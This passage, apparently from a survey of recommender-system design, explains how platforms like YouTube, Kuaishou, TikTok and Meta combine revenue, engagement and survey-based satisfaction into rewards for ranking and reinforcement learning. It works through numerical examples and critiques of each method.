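Since the floor is a constant, this ranks videos exactly as the earlier score does. The multiplier is the number of satisfied clicks the company gives up for the last cent of revenue the floor requires. When C alone meets the floor, the multiplier is zero. With a revenue term, the company chooses the weight on revenue and then finds out how much it earns, whereas with a floor it chooses the minimum it must earn and the weight follows from that.

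A system can find the multiplier by trial and error, raising λ after a day of too little revenue and lowering it after a day of too much. Suppose the floor is 0.125 cents per showing, λ starts at 0.08, and each day it changes by 0.2 times the shortfall or surplus. On the first day the system shows C and earns 0.09 cents, a shortfall of 0.035, so λ rises to 0.087. On the second it shows B and earns 0.16 cents, a surplus of 0.035, so λ drops back to 0.08. The system keeps alternating between C and B, which produces the half-and-half mix. A real service has millions of choices to make, so λ usually moves more smoothly, and the system can raise revenue first where doing so harms users least. A floor on revenue over many visits calls for reinforcement learning.

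The two designs respond differently when advertising prices change. If prices double, B's advantage grows to 0.14 cents and the tie moves down to a λ of about 0.043. A system with λ fixed at 0.05 then switches from C to B, so viewers get a worse video because advertisers are paying more. Under the floor, the system can keep showing C, which now earns 0.18 cents and meets the target by itself. If prices instead fall by a quarter, B earns only 0.12 cents and no mix of the videos can reach 0.125. The multiplier λ then rises every day, and the system will promote almost anything that earns more, even if it satisfies very few people. A company that uses a floor should therefore cap λ and accept missing the target in bad months.

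### How combined scores go wrong

Correlated signals can make a score count the same thing twice. Advertising revenue, for example, tends to rise with watch time. If the designer adds 0.002 points per second of expected viewing to the three-video score, C's lead over B shrinks from 0.006 to 0.0036, and B overtakes it once λ passes about 0.051. The same revenue weight of λ = 0.06 that used to favour C now favours B. A typical symptom is that deleting one signal hardly changes the ranking, because another carries the same information. Wang and colleagues remove highly correlated signals before choosing which ones to reward. A designer can also keep both signals and reduce their weights.

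Weights also become outdated. If a redesign makes the like button easier to reach and doubles the number of likes, a weight of 0.5 has the effect that a weight of 1 had before. Retraining a model can also change a weight's effect, since a new version may rank posts correctly but overestimate every probability. People's interests change too, and Wang and colleagues warn that fixed targets can stop matching the behaviour that predicts long-term use. If a term's average contribution drifts while its weight stays the same, the weight may be out of date. Regularly comparing predicted and actual rates will catch faulty probabilities, but a change in what a like means requires new surveys or experiments.

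A revenue term can determine the ranking even when it is a small part of the score. When λ is 0.1, revenue makes up only 14% of C's score and 25% of B's, but it decides which video ranks first. A better check than revenue's share of the score is to rerank a sample of feeds with λ set to zero and count how often the top item changes. The usual metrics may not reveal the problem. Over a thousand showings, switching from C to B raises clicks from 60 to 80, watch time from 3 hours to 3 hours 20 minutes, and revenue from 90 cents to $1.60, but lowers the number of satisfied viewers from 54 to 48.

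## Recommendation as a reinforcement learning problem

Unlike most of the scores described so far, reinforcement learning credits an item with later rewards as well as the immediate response. The first novel in a series can then get credit for making the second a good recommendation, and an item that drives users away gets less credit because the rewards from their future activity are lost. This accounts for delayed effects, but it does not show whether the clicks, minutes or purchases that make up the reward were worth anything to the user.

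### The designer's choices

The designer first chooses the state, which is the information about the user that the policy receives. *RecoMind* (Ben Ayed, Singh and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Pinterest, uses a numerical summary of the user's interests plus the last few recommendations and the user's response to each. The state should contain whatever helps to predict both the user's next response and the next state. *Reinforcement Learning for Slate-based Recommender Systems* (Ie, Jain and colleagues, 2019) argues that the inputs to a company's existing recommender usually suffice, because engineers have already refined them to predict responses. But inputs chosen to predict clicks may not distinguish contented users from regretful ones, and the policy would then treat both alike. Because recommendations affect the state, a policy that optimizes long-term reward may also be able to increase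 that reward by altering people's tastes.

The designer next chooses what counts as an action. It can be a single item, which in RecoMind means choosing from 100 million, or a whole page. There are about 2.6 × 10²³ ways to pick ten items from 1,000 candidates, ignoring order, so designers look for something simpler. In *Two-Stage Constrained Actor-Critic for Short Video Recommendation* (Cai, Xue and colleagues, 2023), from the Chinese short-video company Kuaishou, the policy outputs a list of numbers describing what the user wants at that moment, and the system shows the video that best fits this description.

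An episode is the period over which rewards add up. For Cai and colleagues, it starts when the user opens the app and ends when the user leaves. The reward doesn't change if the user regrets the session and deletes the app the next morning. Longer episodes can account for this, but they need records that companies may not keep. In another Kuaishou paper, *Reinforce Lifelong Interaction Value of User-Author Pairs for Large-Scale Recommendation Systems*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2025) follow each user's whole relationship with each author. The company's logs let them link only 47% of interactions to the previous one between the same user and author, so they trained a model to guess the missing states.

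The sequential formulation still requires choosing weights for the immediate reward. Li and colleagues give a reward of 1 for each click, view of reasonable length, follow and gift (which users pay for). Clicks occur about 3% of the time and gifts about 0.01%, so clicks contribute about 300 times as much to the total reward.

Finally, the designer sets the discount factor, γ. Cai and colleagues used 0.95 per video for one of the models they tested. At that value, a reward 14 videos away counts slightly less than half as much as an immediate one, and if each video lasts 30 seconds, that reward is only seven minutes away. Ie and colleagues discount by time instead, since visits to YouTube may be hours or weeks apart. They multiply a later reward by γ^(t/c), where t is the time between visits and c sets the time scale.

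### How the discount factor changes the recommendation

Suppose item X earns a reward of 1 and ends the session, like a recipe that gives someone what they came for. Item Y earns 0.6, and with probability 0.8 the session then continues in the same way, with another item like Y. If V is the value of recommending Y, then:

V = 0.6 + 0.8γV, so V = 0.6/(1 − 0.8γ)

When γ is 0, Y is worth 0.6 and the system recommends X. The two tie when γ is 0.5. When γ is 0.9, Y is worth 2.14, more than twice as much as X.

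That is the right answer if Y is a lesson in a course the user wants to take. But Y could also be a clip that people regret watching. The 0.8 would then be what Kleinberg and colleagues call moreishness, the chance that the user continues to another item on impulse. A session of such clips lasts five items on average and earns a total reward of 3 before discounting. If each clip leaves the user 0.2 units of utility worse off than doing something else, the session leaves them 1 unit worse off.

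The formula includes the chance that the user continues but not why they continue. A team that raises γ to stop its system from favouring clickbait might therefore make it favour compulsive scrolling instead.

### REINFORCE at YouTube

An early large-scale application came from YouTube, where Chen, Beutel and colleagues (2018), in *Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System*, adapted an algorithm called REINFORCE. Their model was one of several that nominated videos for a separate ranking model to score. It learned from records of past recommendations in three steps:

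1. The policy, a neural network, reads the user's history and gives each video a probability of being recommended.
2. For each recommendation in the records, the system adds up the discounted rewards that followed it, over a period of 4 to 10 hours. A video that the user didn't click earns nothing itself.
3. Training raises the probability of recommending that video to users in a similar state, with a force proportional to the total.

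The total reward therefore acts as a weight on each training example. If one recommendation led to a total of 20 and another to 5, the first gets four times the weight.

The records are biased because they came from older policies, which favoured some videos over others. Chen and colleagues illustrate this with ten items whose rewards range from 1 to 10, and records in which the worst item appears ten times as often as the best. Without a correction, the new policy chooses items in proportion to their reward times their frequency in the records. The best item (10 × 1) gets the same probability as the worst (1 × 10), about 4.5%, while the two middle items get 13.6% each.

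Off-policy correction solves this by multiplying each example's weight by π/β, where π is the new policy's probability of showing the item and β is the old policy's. If the new policy would show a video 20% of the time and the old policy showed it 5% of the time, the example's weight is multiplied by four. In the simulation, the corrected policy learned to choose the best item every time.

An exact correction would also multiply by the ratios for all later recommendations in the episode. Ten ratios of 2 would give a weight of 1,024, so a few examples with large weights could dominate training. Chen and colleagues used only the ratio for the current recommendation and capped it at about 20. When they raised the cap to about 148, viewing time fell by 0.52%. *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction* (2026) addresses the harder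 problem of correcting several steps at once.

YouTube also had to fill a page, but a policy trained to choose one item puts nearly all its probability on the best video. Chen and colleagues therefore multiplied each update by K(1 − π)^(K−1), where π is the probability of choosing the video and K is the number of items the policy draws. With a K of 16, a video with almost no chance of being chosen gets 16 times the usual update. Once its probability reaches 20%, the video is already very likely to appear on the page, so the multiplier is down to 0.56, which leaves room for other good videos.

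In live tests, the basic correction nearly tripled the share of nominations from outside the top ranks. Viewing time didn't change significantly, but people viewed 0.53% more videos, which Chen and colleagues took as a sign of greater enjoyment. The correction for whole pages then raised viewing time by 0.85% and lowered the number of videos viewed by 0.16%. They counted this as a better experience too, although they had treated a rise in videos viewed as a good sign in the earlier test. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) adds that the gains can't be summed, because each improved system became the control for the next test.

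The results are good evidence that the corrections helped the system obtain more reward. Both arms of every test used the same reward function, so the results cannot show whether that function was good.

### SlateQ: from pages to single items

Ie and colleagues, also at Google, took a different approach to pages, or "slates". Their method, SlateQ, predicts the long-term value of each item and uses those predictions to value a page. They assume that a user picks at most one item from a page, and that the reward and the user's next state depend only on the item picked. Then:

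value of a page = the sum, over its items, of P(user picks the item) × value of the item if picked

Suppose a page contains X and Y from the earlier example. The user picks X 30% of the time, Y 20% of the time and otherwise nothing, and picking nothing is worth 0. With a γ of 0.9, the page is worth 0.3 × 1 + 0.2 × 2.14 = 0.73. Y contributes 0.43 of this and X contributes 0.3, so Y goes at the top even though the user picks it less often. With a γ of 0, Y would contribute 0.12 and X would go first.

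The system has to learn the item values from experience. Each time a user picks an item, it calculates a target:

target = reward + γ × value of the next page

The system then moves its estimate partway towards the target. If the estimate for Y is 1.5, the reward is 0.6 and the next page is worth 1.2, the target is 0.6 + 0.9 × 1.2 = 1.68. A learning rate of 0.1 moves the estimate to 1.518. The reward is the only observed part of the target, and the rest is the system's prediction of later rewards.

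Breaking pages into items made learning much easier. In a simulation with pages of three items, SlateQ produced 6.3% more engagement than random recommendations. A method that treated each of 1,140 possible pages as a separate action produced only 2.2% more and took about six times as long to train. In a three-week test on YouTube's home page, Ie and colleagues replaced the estimate of immediate engagement in the ranking score with SlateQ's estimate of long-term engagement, and engagement rose significantly.

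In another of their simulations, the best far-sighted policy recommended noticeably better documents than one that considered only the immediate response. This result depended on the simulation's design. The researchers had built it so that good documents used up less of a user's limited time, which made sessions longer and so increased engagement. If moreish content had lengthened the sessions instead, the same algorithm would have learned to recommend that.

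### Constrained learning at Kuaishou

Cai and colleagues wanted to maximise watch time without losing too many likes, shares and comments. They set a minimum for each of these responses, like the revenue floor described earlier. The standard solution again adds the responses to watch time in one reward with a multiplier λ, but they found that this works badly when some responses are much rarer than others.

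In public data from a short-video app, users clicked on 38% of videos and marked 0.05% as "hated". A policy trained on the combined reward increased estimated hates by 28% compared with imitating the existing recommender. The same approach with a separate prediction for each response reduced them by 8%. Even a correctly chosen weight may have little effect if the model can't learn when the rare response will occur.

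Their method belongs to a family called actor-critic learning. The actor is the policy, and the critic is a model that predicts the total reward still to come. If an action turns out better than the critic predicted, training makes the actor more likely to repeat it. The size of this surprise is the action's "advantage". Cai and colleagues give each response its own critic, which can also have its own discount factor, and train in two stages. They first train a policy to maximise interactions such as shares and comments. They then train a second policy to maximise watch time while staying close to the first:

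π(a) ∝ π₂(a) × e^(A(a)/λ)

Here π₂(a) is the probability that the interaction policy chooses action a, and A(a) is the action's advantage in watch time. A large λ keeps the final policy close to the interaction policy. Suppose the interaction policy chooses a tutorial 60% of the time and a prank 40% of the time, and the prank's watch-time advantage is 1 unit higher. With a λ of 5, the final policy chooses the prank 45% of the time. This rises to 64% with a λ of 1 and 99% with a λ of 0.2.

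The table shows the live results, compared with the platform's usual ranking model:

| Policy | Watch time | Shares | Downloads | Comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One combined reward | +0.309% | −0.707% | +0.153% | −1.313% |
| Interactions only | +0.117% | +5.008% | +1.952% | −0.101% |
| Two-stage method | +0.379% | +3.376% | +1.733% | −0.619% |

The two-stage method beat the combined reward on every measure. But keeping a policy close to another doesn't guarantee a minimum on any measure, and someone still has to choose λ. Comments fell under all three policies, though only the drop under the combined reward was significant by Cai and colleagues' 1% threshold. They trained the models for a few days and compared them over a single day, so the test gives little evidence about long-term effects.

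### Practising on simulated users

Ben Ayed and colleagues train RecoMind's policy on simulated users because untested recommendations can annoy real ones. They use the company's existing model for predicting responses as the simulator. The policy recommends an item, the simulator produces a response, and the response becomes part of the state. This repeats until the simulated user leaves. The reward for each recommendation is an ordinary ranking score calculated from the model's predictions.

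Ben Ayed and colleagues consider this an advantage, because it keeps the new policy close to one that already works. But it also carries over any fault in the old weights, which the policy now optimizes for over a whole session. In a live test on a video platform, RecoMind increased the number of videos watched for more than ten seconds by 15.81%. Among sessions with at least ten interactions, it increased session depth by 4.71%. The paper calls these improvements in "in-session user satisfaction", but both metrics measure engagement.

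A simulator also needs a rule for when users leave. In *Reinforcement Learning with Conformal Action Sets* (2026), the reward comes from clicks and likes, and a session ends when the simulated user runs out of patience, which depends on how they respond to the recommendations. As in the SlateQ simulation, this kind of rule mostly excludes people who keep watching things they don't like.

### Rewards for generative recommenders

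Reinforcement learning has become a standard step in training generative recommenders. *HGenPush* (2026), a paper on push notifications, explains that learning to predict the next item isn't enough to meet the varied demands on a recommender or business constraints. Kuaishou's OneRec, the best-documented example of a generative recommender trained this way, represents each video as a short code and generates the code of the next video to show. It first learns to imitate past recommendations, then uses reinforcement learning to improve on them.

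The first paper, *OneRec* (2025), used a reward model to score whole sessions and select examples for the system to learn from. The *OneRec Technical Report* (2025) describes a version in which a neural network gives each video a "P-Score", a personalised prediction that combines clicks, likes, long views and other responses. Kuaishou's engineers wanted to avoid hand-tuning the weights of a ranking score, but they still set a weight for each type of response when training this network.

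For a sample of users, the system generates 512 videos, scores them all and compares each score with the average:

advantage = (score − average score)/standard deviation

Three videos with scores of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 would have advantages of −1.22, 0 and 1.22. Training makes the third more likely and the first less likely. This is a version of GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a method that AI companies also use to train language models. It uses no discount factor and no later videos, which is equivalent to setting γ to 0. The system uses reinforcement learning to find videos with higher scores, without planning a sequence.

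The engineers also tested a simpler reward, the predicted chance that the user would view the video. With 32 candidates per request, OneRec without reinforcement learning raised watch time by 1.62% over Kuaishou's older system and reduced the number of videos viewed by 4.18%. Training on the simpler reward increased the gain in watch time to 3.17% and the drop in videos viewed to 9.87%. But with 512 candidates, the same training made both changes slightly smaller.

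In a further test, the system learned from its own latest recommendations instead of those of the original model. The predicted chance of a view rose by 5.6%, but time spent in the app rose by only about 0.04%. The engineers attributed this to "slight reward hacking", in which a policy raises its reward without achieving what the reward was meant to measure. The P-Score raised watch time, time in the app and the number of videos viewed by about 0.2% each on the main app.

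The *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025) bases rewards on what users did instead of on predictions. The system compares how long a user watched a video with how long the same user watched others of similar length. If someone watched a video for 40 seconds, and watched 18 of 20 videos of similar length for 40 seconds or less, the score is 0.9. Videos with scores in the top quarter of each batch get a reward of 1, videos that the user disliked get −1, and all others get 0.

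Using user feedback as the reward avoids mistakes in a reward model. The report says it also avoids reward hacking, but a clip that holds someone longer than they wanted earns the same reward of 1 as a video they were glad to find. Kuaishou chose watch time because it is plentiful and closely correlated with the company's main metrics, including time in the app. In live tests on the main app, that time rose by 0.27% with the reward model and 0.30% with user feedback. Comments rose by 15.5% with the reward model, which covers several kinds of response, but by only 0.9% with user feedback, which was based mainly on watch time.

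*Reinforced Preference Optimization for Recommendation* (2025) reports a similar problem with predicted rewards. Rewards based on another model's scores kept rising even when the recommendations became less accurate. A plain reward for generating the correct item was more robust, but "correct" meant the item the user had chosen next in the records, so this still rewards the model for matching past behaviour.

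*Adaptive Loss Balancing for Noise-Robust GRPO in Generative Recommendation* (Xu, Yao and Zou, 2026), a paper from the Chinese retailer JD.com, attributes unreliable rewards to rankers that learned only from items earlier systems chose to show. Its method applies reinforcement learning only to examples where the reward seems trustworthy, and otherwise imitates past choices. *Better Rankers, Worse Retrievers* (2026) reports that this kind of training can improve the top of a list while making the model worse at finding the hundreds of candidates that later stages need, which may happen even when the reward is accurate.

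### Bonuses that leave the best policy unchanged

Designers often add bonuses to a reward to help a system learn faster. This practice, called reward shaping, can go wrong. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) describes a simulated cyclist that earned a bonus for moving towards its goal. It learned to ride in circles because it was not penalised for moving away.

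They proved that one kind of bonus is safe. The designer gives every state a number, its potential Φ, and pays a bonus for moving from state s to state s′:

bonus = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Over a whole episode, the potential added on entering a state is subtracted on leaving it. If the final state has a potential of 0, the discounted bonuses add up to −Φ(s₀), where s₀ is the starting state. Every policy's total changes by the same amount, so the best policy does not change.

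A bonus for engagement doesn't have this form. In the earlier example with γ at 0.4, item X is worth 1 and item Y is worth 0.88, so the system recommends X. If every item watched earns a bonus of 0.3, X is worth 1.3, but Y is worth 0.9/0.68 = 1.32 because each further item the user watches adds the bonus again, so the system switches to Y.

For comparison, if being in a session has a potential of 0.3 and having left has a potential of 0, X and Y each lose 0.3, falling to 0.7 and 0.58, so X stays ahead. A potential-based bonus can reward progress within a session, but it can't make a longer session preferable to a shorter one unless the original reward already did.

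The guarantee concerns the best possible policy, and a system with limited data may still learn a different one. It also doesn't cover every change called shaping. When Kuaishou found that OneRec was showing more videos from viral content farms, it reduced those videos' P-Scores whenever they exceeded a set share of recommendations. This "reward shaping" cut their exposure by 9.59% without reducing watch time. Christakopoulou and colleagues use the same term for adding predicted satisfaction to YouTube-style REINFORCE. Both changes are meant to alter which recommendations are best, so a designer has to justify them as changes to the goal.

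REINFORCE and SlateQ can each maximize either minutes watched or predicted satisfaction. Reinforcement learning can increase a given reward, but the designer still needs evidence from outside the algorithm that the reward reflects what is good for users.

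## Asking users and putting their answers in the reward

The most direct way to learn what a recommendation was worth to someone is to ask them. Several large platforms now show one-question surveys in the feed and use the answers in the reward, following much the same procedure. The company writes a question, shows it after a random sample of recommendations, and corrects for differences between the people who answer and those who don't. It then trains a satisfaction model to predict how a user would have answered about any item, includes the prediction in the reward, and tests the result on live users.

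### Choosing a question and whom to ask

Small differences in wording change what the reward measures. TikTok asks people whether they liked a video they recently watched, according to *USM* (Yu, Wen and colleagues, 2024). Facebook asks how well a video matches the user's interests. Kuaishou asks "Are you satisfied with this video?" Kuaishou researchers Li, He and colleagues (2026) argue in *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* that the satisfaction question captures the immediate experience, whereas questions about interests capture longer-lasting tastes. Someone who follows celebrity gossip could truthfully say that a clip matched their interests and satisfied them, but wasn't worth their time.

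In a second survey, TikTok asks users whether a video is suitable for the platform. Those who answer no, or "only for 18+", then choose a reason, for example that the video is violent, hateful or sexually suggestive. TikTok can give each reason its own weight in the ranking score, which it couldn't do with a plain dislike.

The designer must also decide which recommendations to ask about. In *Retentive Relevance*, a Meta paper presented at ICWSM in 2026, Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues describe surveys that appeared at random throughout the feed, whether the user had watched a video or skipped it. Kuaishou asks only after someone has watched for seven seconds or reached the halfway point, so that the answer reflects a proper viewing, but it therefore gets no answers about videos that people reject at once. Google's surveys, described by Christakopoulou and colleagues, have a similar gap because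 they ask about items from the user's recent engagement history.

Even a large platform collects few answers. Kuaishou attaches a questionnaire to about 0.5% of video views, and people click on fewer than 2% of the questionnaires, so it gets less than one answer per 10,000 views. Sending more questionnaires would interrupt users more often.

### Correcting for who answers

Sending surveys at random doesn't produce a random sample of answers, because users choose which surveys to answer. Most of the ratings that Christakopoulou and colleagues collected were high, perhaps because people prefer to answer about things they enjoyed.

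Designers usually correct for uneven response rates with inverse propensity weighting. They divide each answer by the person's estimated chance of answering, so that people who rarely answer count for more when they do. Suppose a company sends 5,000 surveys to keen users, of whom 4% answer and 80% are satisfied, and 5,000 to other users, of whom 1% answer and 50% are satisfied. It receives 200 answers from the keen users and 50 from the others. Of these 250 answers, 185 (74%) are positive, but only 65% of all 10,000 people are satisfied. Weighting each keen user's answer by 25 (1 ÷ 0.04) and each other answer by 100 (1 ÷ 0.01) gives exactly 65%.

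TikTok trains a separate model to predict who will submit a survey, and one of its most important inputs is how many surveys the person has submitted before. Bakhshi and colleagues weight answers so that respondents resemble the people who received the survey in age, region, time on the platform and activity. They also trim extreme weights, since a person with a 0.1% chance of answering would otherwise count a thousand times. An earlier Google study, *Deconfounding User Satisfaction Estimation from Response Rate Bias* (Christakopoulou, Traverse and colleagues, 2020), found that weighting improved predictions where response rates were low without making them worse elsewhere. Ranking by the corrected predictions also raised satisfaction in live tests.

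Weighting corrects only for differences the company can observe. Suppose 10,000 people look identical in the data and half are satisfied, but 3% of the satisfied people answer the survey and only 1% of the others do. The company gets 150 positive answers and 50 negative ones. Everyone has the same estimated chance of answering, so the weights change nothing and satisfaction appears to be 75% instead of 50%. Paying a small random group to answer every survey would reveal such an error, though payment may change how carefully people respond.

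An A/B test doesn't remove the problem either, because users assigned to a version at random still choose whether to answer. *User Sentiment as a Success Metric* (2019) makes this point and proposes ways to adjust for differences in response between the two groups. Suppose 100 satisfied and 100 dissatisfied users answer in the old version. If the new version changes nobody's opinion but leads half of the dissatisfied users to ignore the survey, satisfaction appears to rise from 50% to 67%.

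### Google's satisfaction reward

Christakopoulou and colleagues added predicted satisfaction to the reward of a recommender that already applied REINFORCE, the method used at YouTube, to learn from engagement. People answered only about 2% of the surveys, so just one engagement signal in thousands came with a rating. Those ratings alone would hardly have affected the policy, so the researchers trained a model to predict the missing ones.

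Their network has a shared base that learns to describe users and items from the plentiful engagement data. One branch uses these descriptions to choose recommendations, and another uses them to predict the chance that the user would rate an item 4 or 5 out of 5. Training the second branch doesn't change the shared descriptions, so the few survey answers can't disrupt what the network has learned from engagement. Most ratings were high, so a model could have been right most of the time by predicting that everyone was satisfied. To prevent this, the researchers counted each low rating several times in training, then adjusted the predictions to match the true proportions. A weight of 3 or 5 worked best.

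The reward is engagement multiplied by predicted satisfaction, but it drops to zero if predicted satisfaction is 0.75 or lower. If minutes watched stand in for engagement, the rule works like this:

| Minutes watched | Predicted satisfaction | Reward by multiplication alone | Reward with the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.7 | 7 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.9 | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| 10 | 0.76 | 7.6 | 7.6 |

Multiplication alone still gives ten minutes of doubtful viewing a higher reward than four minutes that the user would probably rate highly. In live tests, it reduced unsatisfied engagement but did not significantly raise satisfied engagement. The threshold did better, but it makes the reward very sensitive to small prediction errors. For ten minutes of viewing, a change in the prediction from 0.74 to 0.76 raises the reward from zero to 7.6. Above the threshold, time still matters more than satisfaction,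 and ten minutes at 0.76 get over twice the reward of four minutes at 0.9.

The threshold may also give some people more influence than others. Christakopoulou and colleagues found that a user's history and context alone predicted ratings as well as the item, its creator and the time the user had spent on it did, perhaps partly because some people rate nearly everything highly. If the model predicts 0.6 for almost everything a strict rater watches, almost all of that person's viewing gets no reward, and the policy learns little from it. A threshold set relative to each user's own average would avoid this, but it would also reward the least bad items shown to someone who dislikes them all.

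The researchers tested the new reward for over a month on a fixed group of users. Satisfied engagement rose by 0.23% and unsatisfied engagement fell by 0.93%. Both figures depend on predicted ratings, because there were too few real ones. The model that predicted these ratings was separate from the one used in the reward and had different inputs. But both models learned from survey answers, and if satisfied users answer more often, both may overestimate satisfaction in the same way.

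Other measures also improved. Five-star ratings rose by 0.48%, and one- and two-star ratings fell by 1.89%. Likes rose by 0.53%, dislikes fell by 1.11%, and dismissals, where a user asks the system to remove an item, fell by 3.03%. The satisfaction model had not used likes, dislikes or dismissals, so these changes are fairly good evidence that people preferred the new recommendations. The effects are small partly because the researchers changed only one of several sources of candidates and left the final ranking alone.

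### Adding predicted answers to a ranking score

Most companies don't use REINFORCE, but they can add predicted answers to an ordinary ranking score. TikTok does this with a weight for each survey answer:

score = w₁ × P(survey answer 1) + w₂ × P(survey answer 2) + … + the existing score

Because the terms are added, enough predicted engagement can always make up for a high chance of dissatisfaction, which Google's threshold prevents. Addition is less sensitive than a threshold to errors in the satisfaction model, but designers again have to choose weights.

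In January 2026, Meta announced a survey model for Facebook Reels, its short-video feed. In a random share of viewing sessions, the company asks users "To what extent does this video match your interests?", with answers from 1 to 5, and it collects thousands of answers a day. It uses them to train a small model whose inputs include the main ranking model's existing predictions, such as the chance of a like. In effect, the answers help set the weights on those predictions, which engineers would otherwise have set by judgment.

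When Facebook's earlier rules for guessing people's interests identified a match, users agreed 48.3% of the time. The survey model raised this figure, called precision, to 63.2%. It also raised recall, the share of true matches it finds, from 45.4% to 66.1%, and overall accuracy from 59.5% to 71.5%. More than a third of its positive predictions are still wrong, which may be why Meta gives videos with high predicted interest only a "modest boost", while demoting those with low predicted interest. Meta also uses the model earlier in the process, to find candidates that match a user's interests.

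At Kuaishou, Li and colleagues use the answers to train the main ranking model directly. A separate set of parameters learns from the questionnaires, so that the mass of behavioural data doesn't drown them out. The method then adapts direct preference optimisation, a technique from language models, to pairs of videos. If a user was satisfied with video A but not with video B, training increases this margin:

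margin = log(main score for A ÷ main score for B) − log(satisfaction score for A ÷ satisfaction score for B)

Suppose the main model scores A at 0.3 and B at 0.6, while the satisfaction model scores A at 0.6 and B at 0.3. The margin is −1.39, and it rises to 0 if the main model learns to give the same scores as the satisfaction model. Only the main model ranks videos for users, so the satisfaction model adds no computation after training.

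The table shows what happened when these companies tried their methods on live users. Kuaishou ran its test in two parts of its service.

| System | Survey answers | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| TikTok, after launch | "Inappropriate" −2.06% | Reports −1.75%, dislikes −2.57% |
| Facebook Reels | High ratings +5.4%, low ratings −6.84% | Total engagement +5.2% |
| Kuaishou, first setting | Satisfied +0.93%, dissatisfied −0.65% | Time in app +0.40%, forwards +2.18% |
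| Kuaishou, second setting | Satisfied +0.53%, dissatisfied −1.13% | Time in app +0.34%, forwards +2.05% |

Kuaishou's seven-day retention measure also rose by about 0.04% in both settings. *DrEM* (2026), which corrects for unreliable predictions of user behaviour, reports a further 0.020% gain when added to Kuaishou's questionnaire method.

Survey answers and engagement improved together at both Facebook and Kuaishou. This is encouraging for a company that fears losing traffic, but it is weaker evidence that surveys protect users from compulsive viewing, because removing clips people regret might well reduce viewing time, at least for some users. Companies also mostly publish changes they were willing to launch, and few would launch one that raised satisfaction but reduced viewing by 5%. Kuaishou's test lasted only a week.

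Li and colleagues checked their questionnaire against behaviour and found that satisfied users watched, liked and shared more than usual, and dissatisfied users less. This agreement suggests that people weren't tapping at random. But the answers can correct behavioural signals only where the two disagree, as when people watch a video to the end and are dissatisfied with it.

### Asking people whether they will come back

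Bakhshi and colleagues chose their question by how well its answers predicted retention. Between December 2024 and January 2025, they put three questions to users of a Meta video feed in 18 countries. The first asked how likely people were to return to the platform "to view more posts like this", and got 63,708 answers. The others asked whether the video was worth their time (76,263 answers) and how well it matched their interests (58,872). Before launching the first question, the researchers tested it on eight Americans, who thought aloud as they answered. This was a small test for a survey used in 18 countries, though the researchers also checked the translations.

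They then predicted whether each person would come back the next day, using 28 days of past activity, that day's activity, the person's response to the video and other details. They added the answer to each question in turn and measured how much the predictions improved. The table includes the ROC AUC, the chance that the model's score is higher for a random person who returned than for a random person who didn't. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

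| Added to the model | Accuracy, all users | AUC, all users | AUC, users with little history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 78.0% | 0.830 | 0.630 |
| Likely to return | 83.0% | 0.860 | 0.700 |
| Worth your time | 78.0% | 0.828 | 0.632 |
| Matches interests | 78.2% | 0.838 | 0.635 |

Only the question about returning made a significant difference. It helped most with users the platform knew little about. Among them, an answer of "very likely" raised the predicted chance of return by 8.3 percentage points, more than any like, share or comment did.

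The company trained a model on the answers and used its predictions to adjust the ranking score. A video gets a fixed boost if its predicted chance of a positive answer is above 0.76 and a penalty proportional to the shortfall if it is below 0.38. In between, its score doesn't change. With an invented boost of 0.1 and penalty rate of 0.5, a video at 0.8 gains 0.1, one at 0.5 is unaffected and one at 0.18 loses 0.5 × (0.38 − 0.18) = 0.1. The researchers set the lower threshold so that about 60% of the demoted videos would be ones the user wouldn't return for, and the other 40% or so would be demoted by mistake.

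In a 14-day A/B test, sessions per user rose by 0.030%, with a margin of error of 0.026. Likes rose by 0.169%, reported content fell by 1.36% and "not interested" feedback fell by 2.6%. Bakhshi and colleagues acknowledge that next-day predictions and a two-week test can't establish that users benefited in the longer term.

The comparison is useful to a company that wants retention, but it is a backwards way to choose a measure of user utility. People's forecasts of whether they will return naturally predict whether they return. A person with a gambling habit could truthfully answer "very likely" when asked whether they will return and "not at all" when asked whether the video was worth their time. Discarding the second question because it doesn't predict retention means discarding the answer that shows something is wrong. The survey then becomes another long-term proxy, an early signal of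 retention.

Bakhshi and colleagues also found that what people's intention to return reflected varied with the video's subject. For videos about learning, motivation and do-it-yourself, it correlated more strongly with whether the video was worth people's time (0.69) than with whether it matched their interests (0.55). For videos about celebrities, technology and fashion, it correlated more strongly with matching their interests (0.65) than with being worth their time (0.51). A reward based on the intention to return may therefore measure value for some kinds of content and mere interest for others.

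There are still reasons to prefer the question about returning. It lets users express a judgment that their clicks may not reveal, and the falls in reports and "not interested" feedback suggest that people disliked less of what they saw. A company can also justify surveys more easily when they help its main business measure. "Worth your time" didn't predict whether users returned the next day, but it may still have an effect over several months. A designer could learn more by asking the same people both questions about the same video. If many say they will return for videos that weren't worth their time, the reward is encouraging a habit they don't value.

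### Letting people describe a whole feed

A survey about one video can't reveal that someone would like less news before bed or a wider range of opinions. Language models can rank posts by a written description of the feed someone wants, but people struggle to write one. *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (Popowski, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an automated interviewer could help.

The interviewer, a language model, first asks what the feed is for, then which topics belong in it, and finally what qualities the posts should have, such as a neutral tone or a link to a source. After each answer, the user rates the preference as mild, moderate or essential. The system turns the conversation into a detailed specification, which a language model uses to remove irrelevant posts and score the rest by how well they fit. One participant first described wanting sports scores and highlights,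 and got a feed mostly about soccer. After the interviewer asked which leagues mattered, the second feed covered American football, basketball, baseball and mixed martial arts.

All 400 participants began by writing their own description. Half then did the interview, while the other half wrote a second description using written advice on what to consider. Each person compared the feeds produced from their two descriptions, which drew on up to 20,000 posts from the social network Bluesky. Of those interviewed, 48% preferred the feed from the interview, 29% preferred their original and 23% had no preference. They liked 56% of the posts in the interview feed and disliked 22%, compared with 50% and 28% in the original. Written advice alone made no significant difference.

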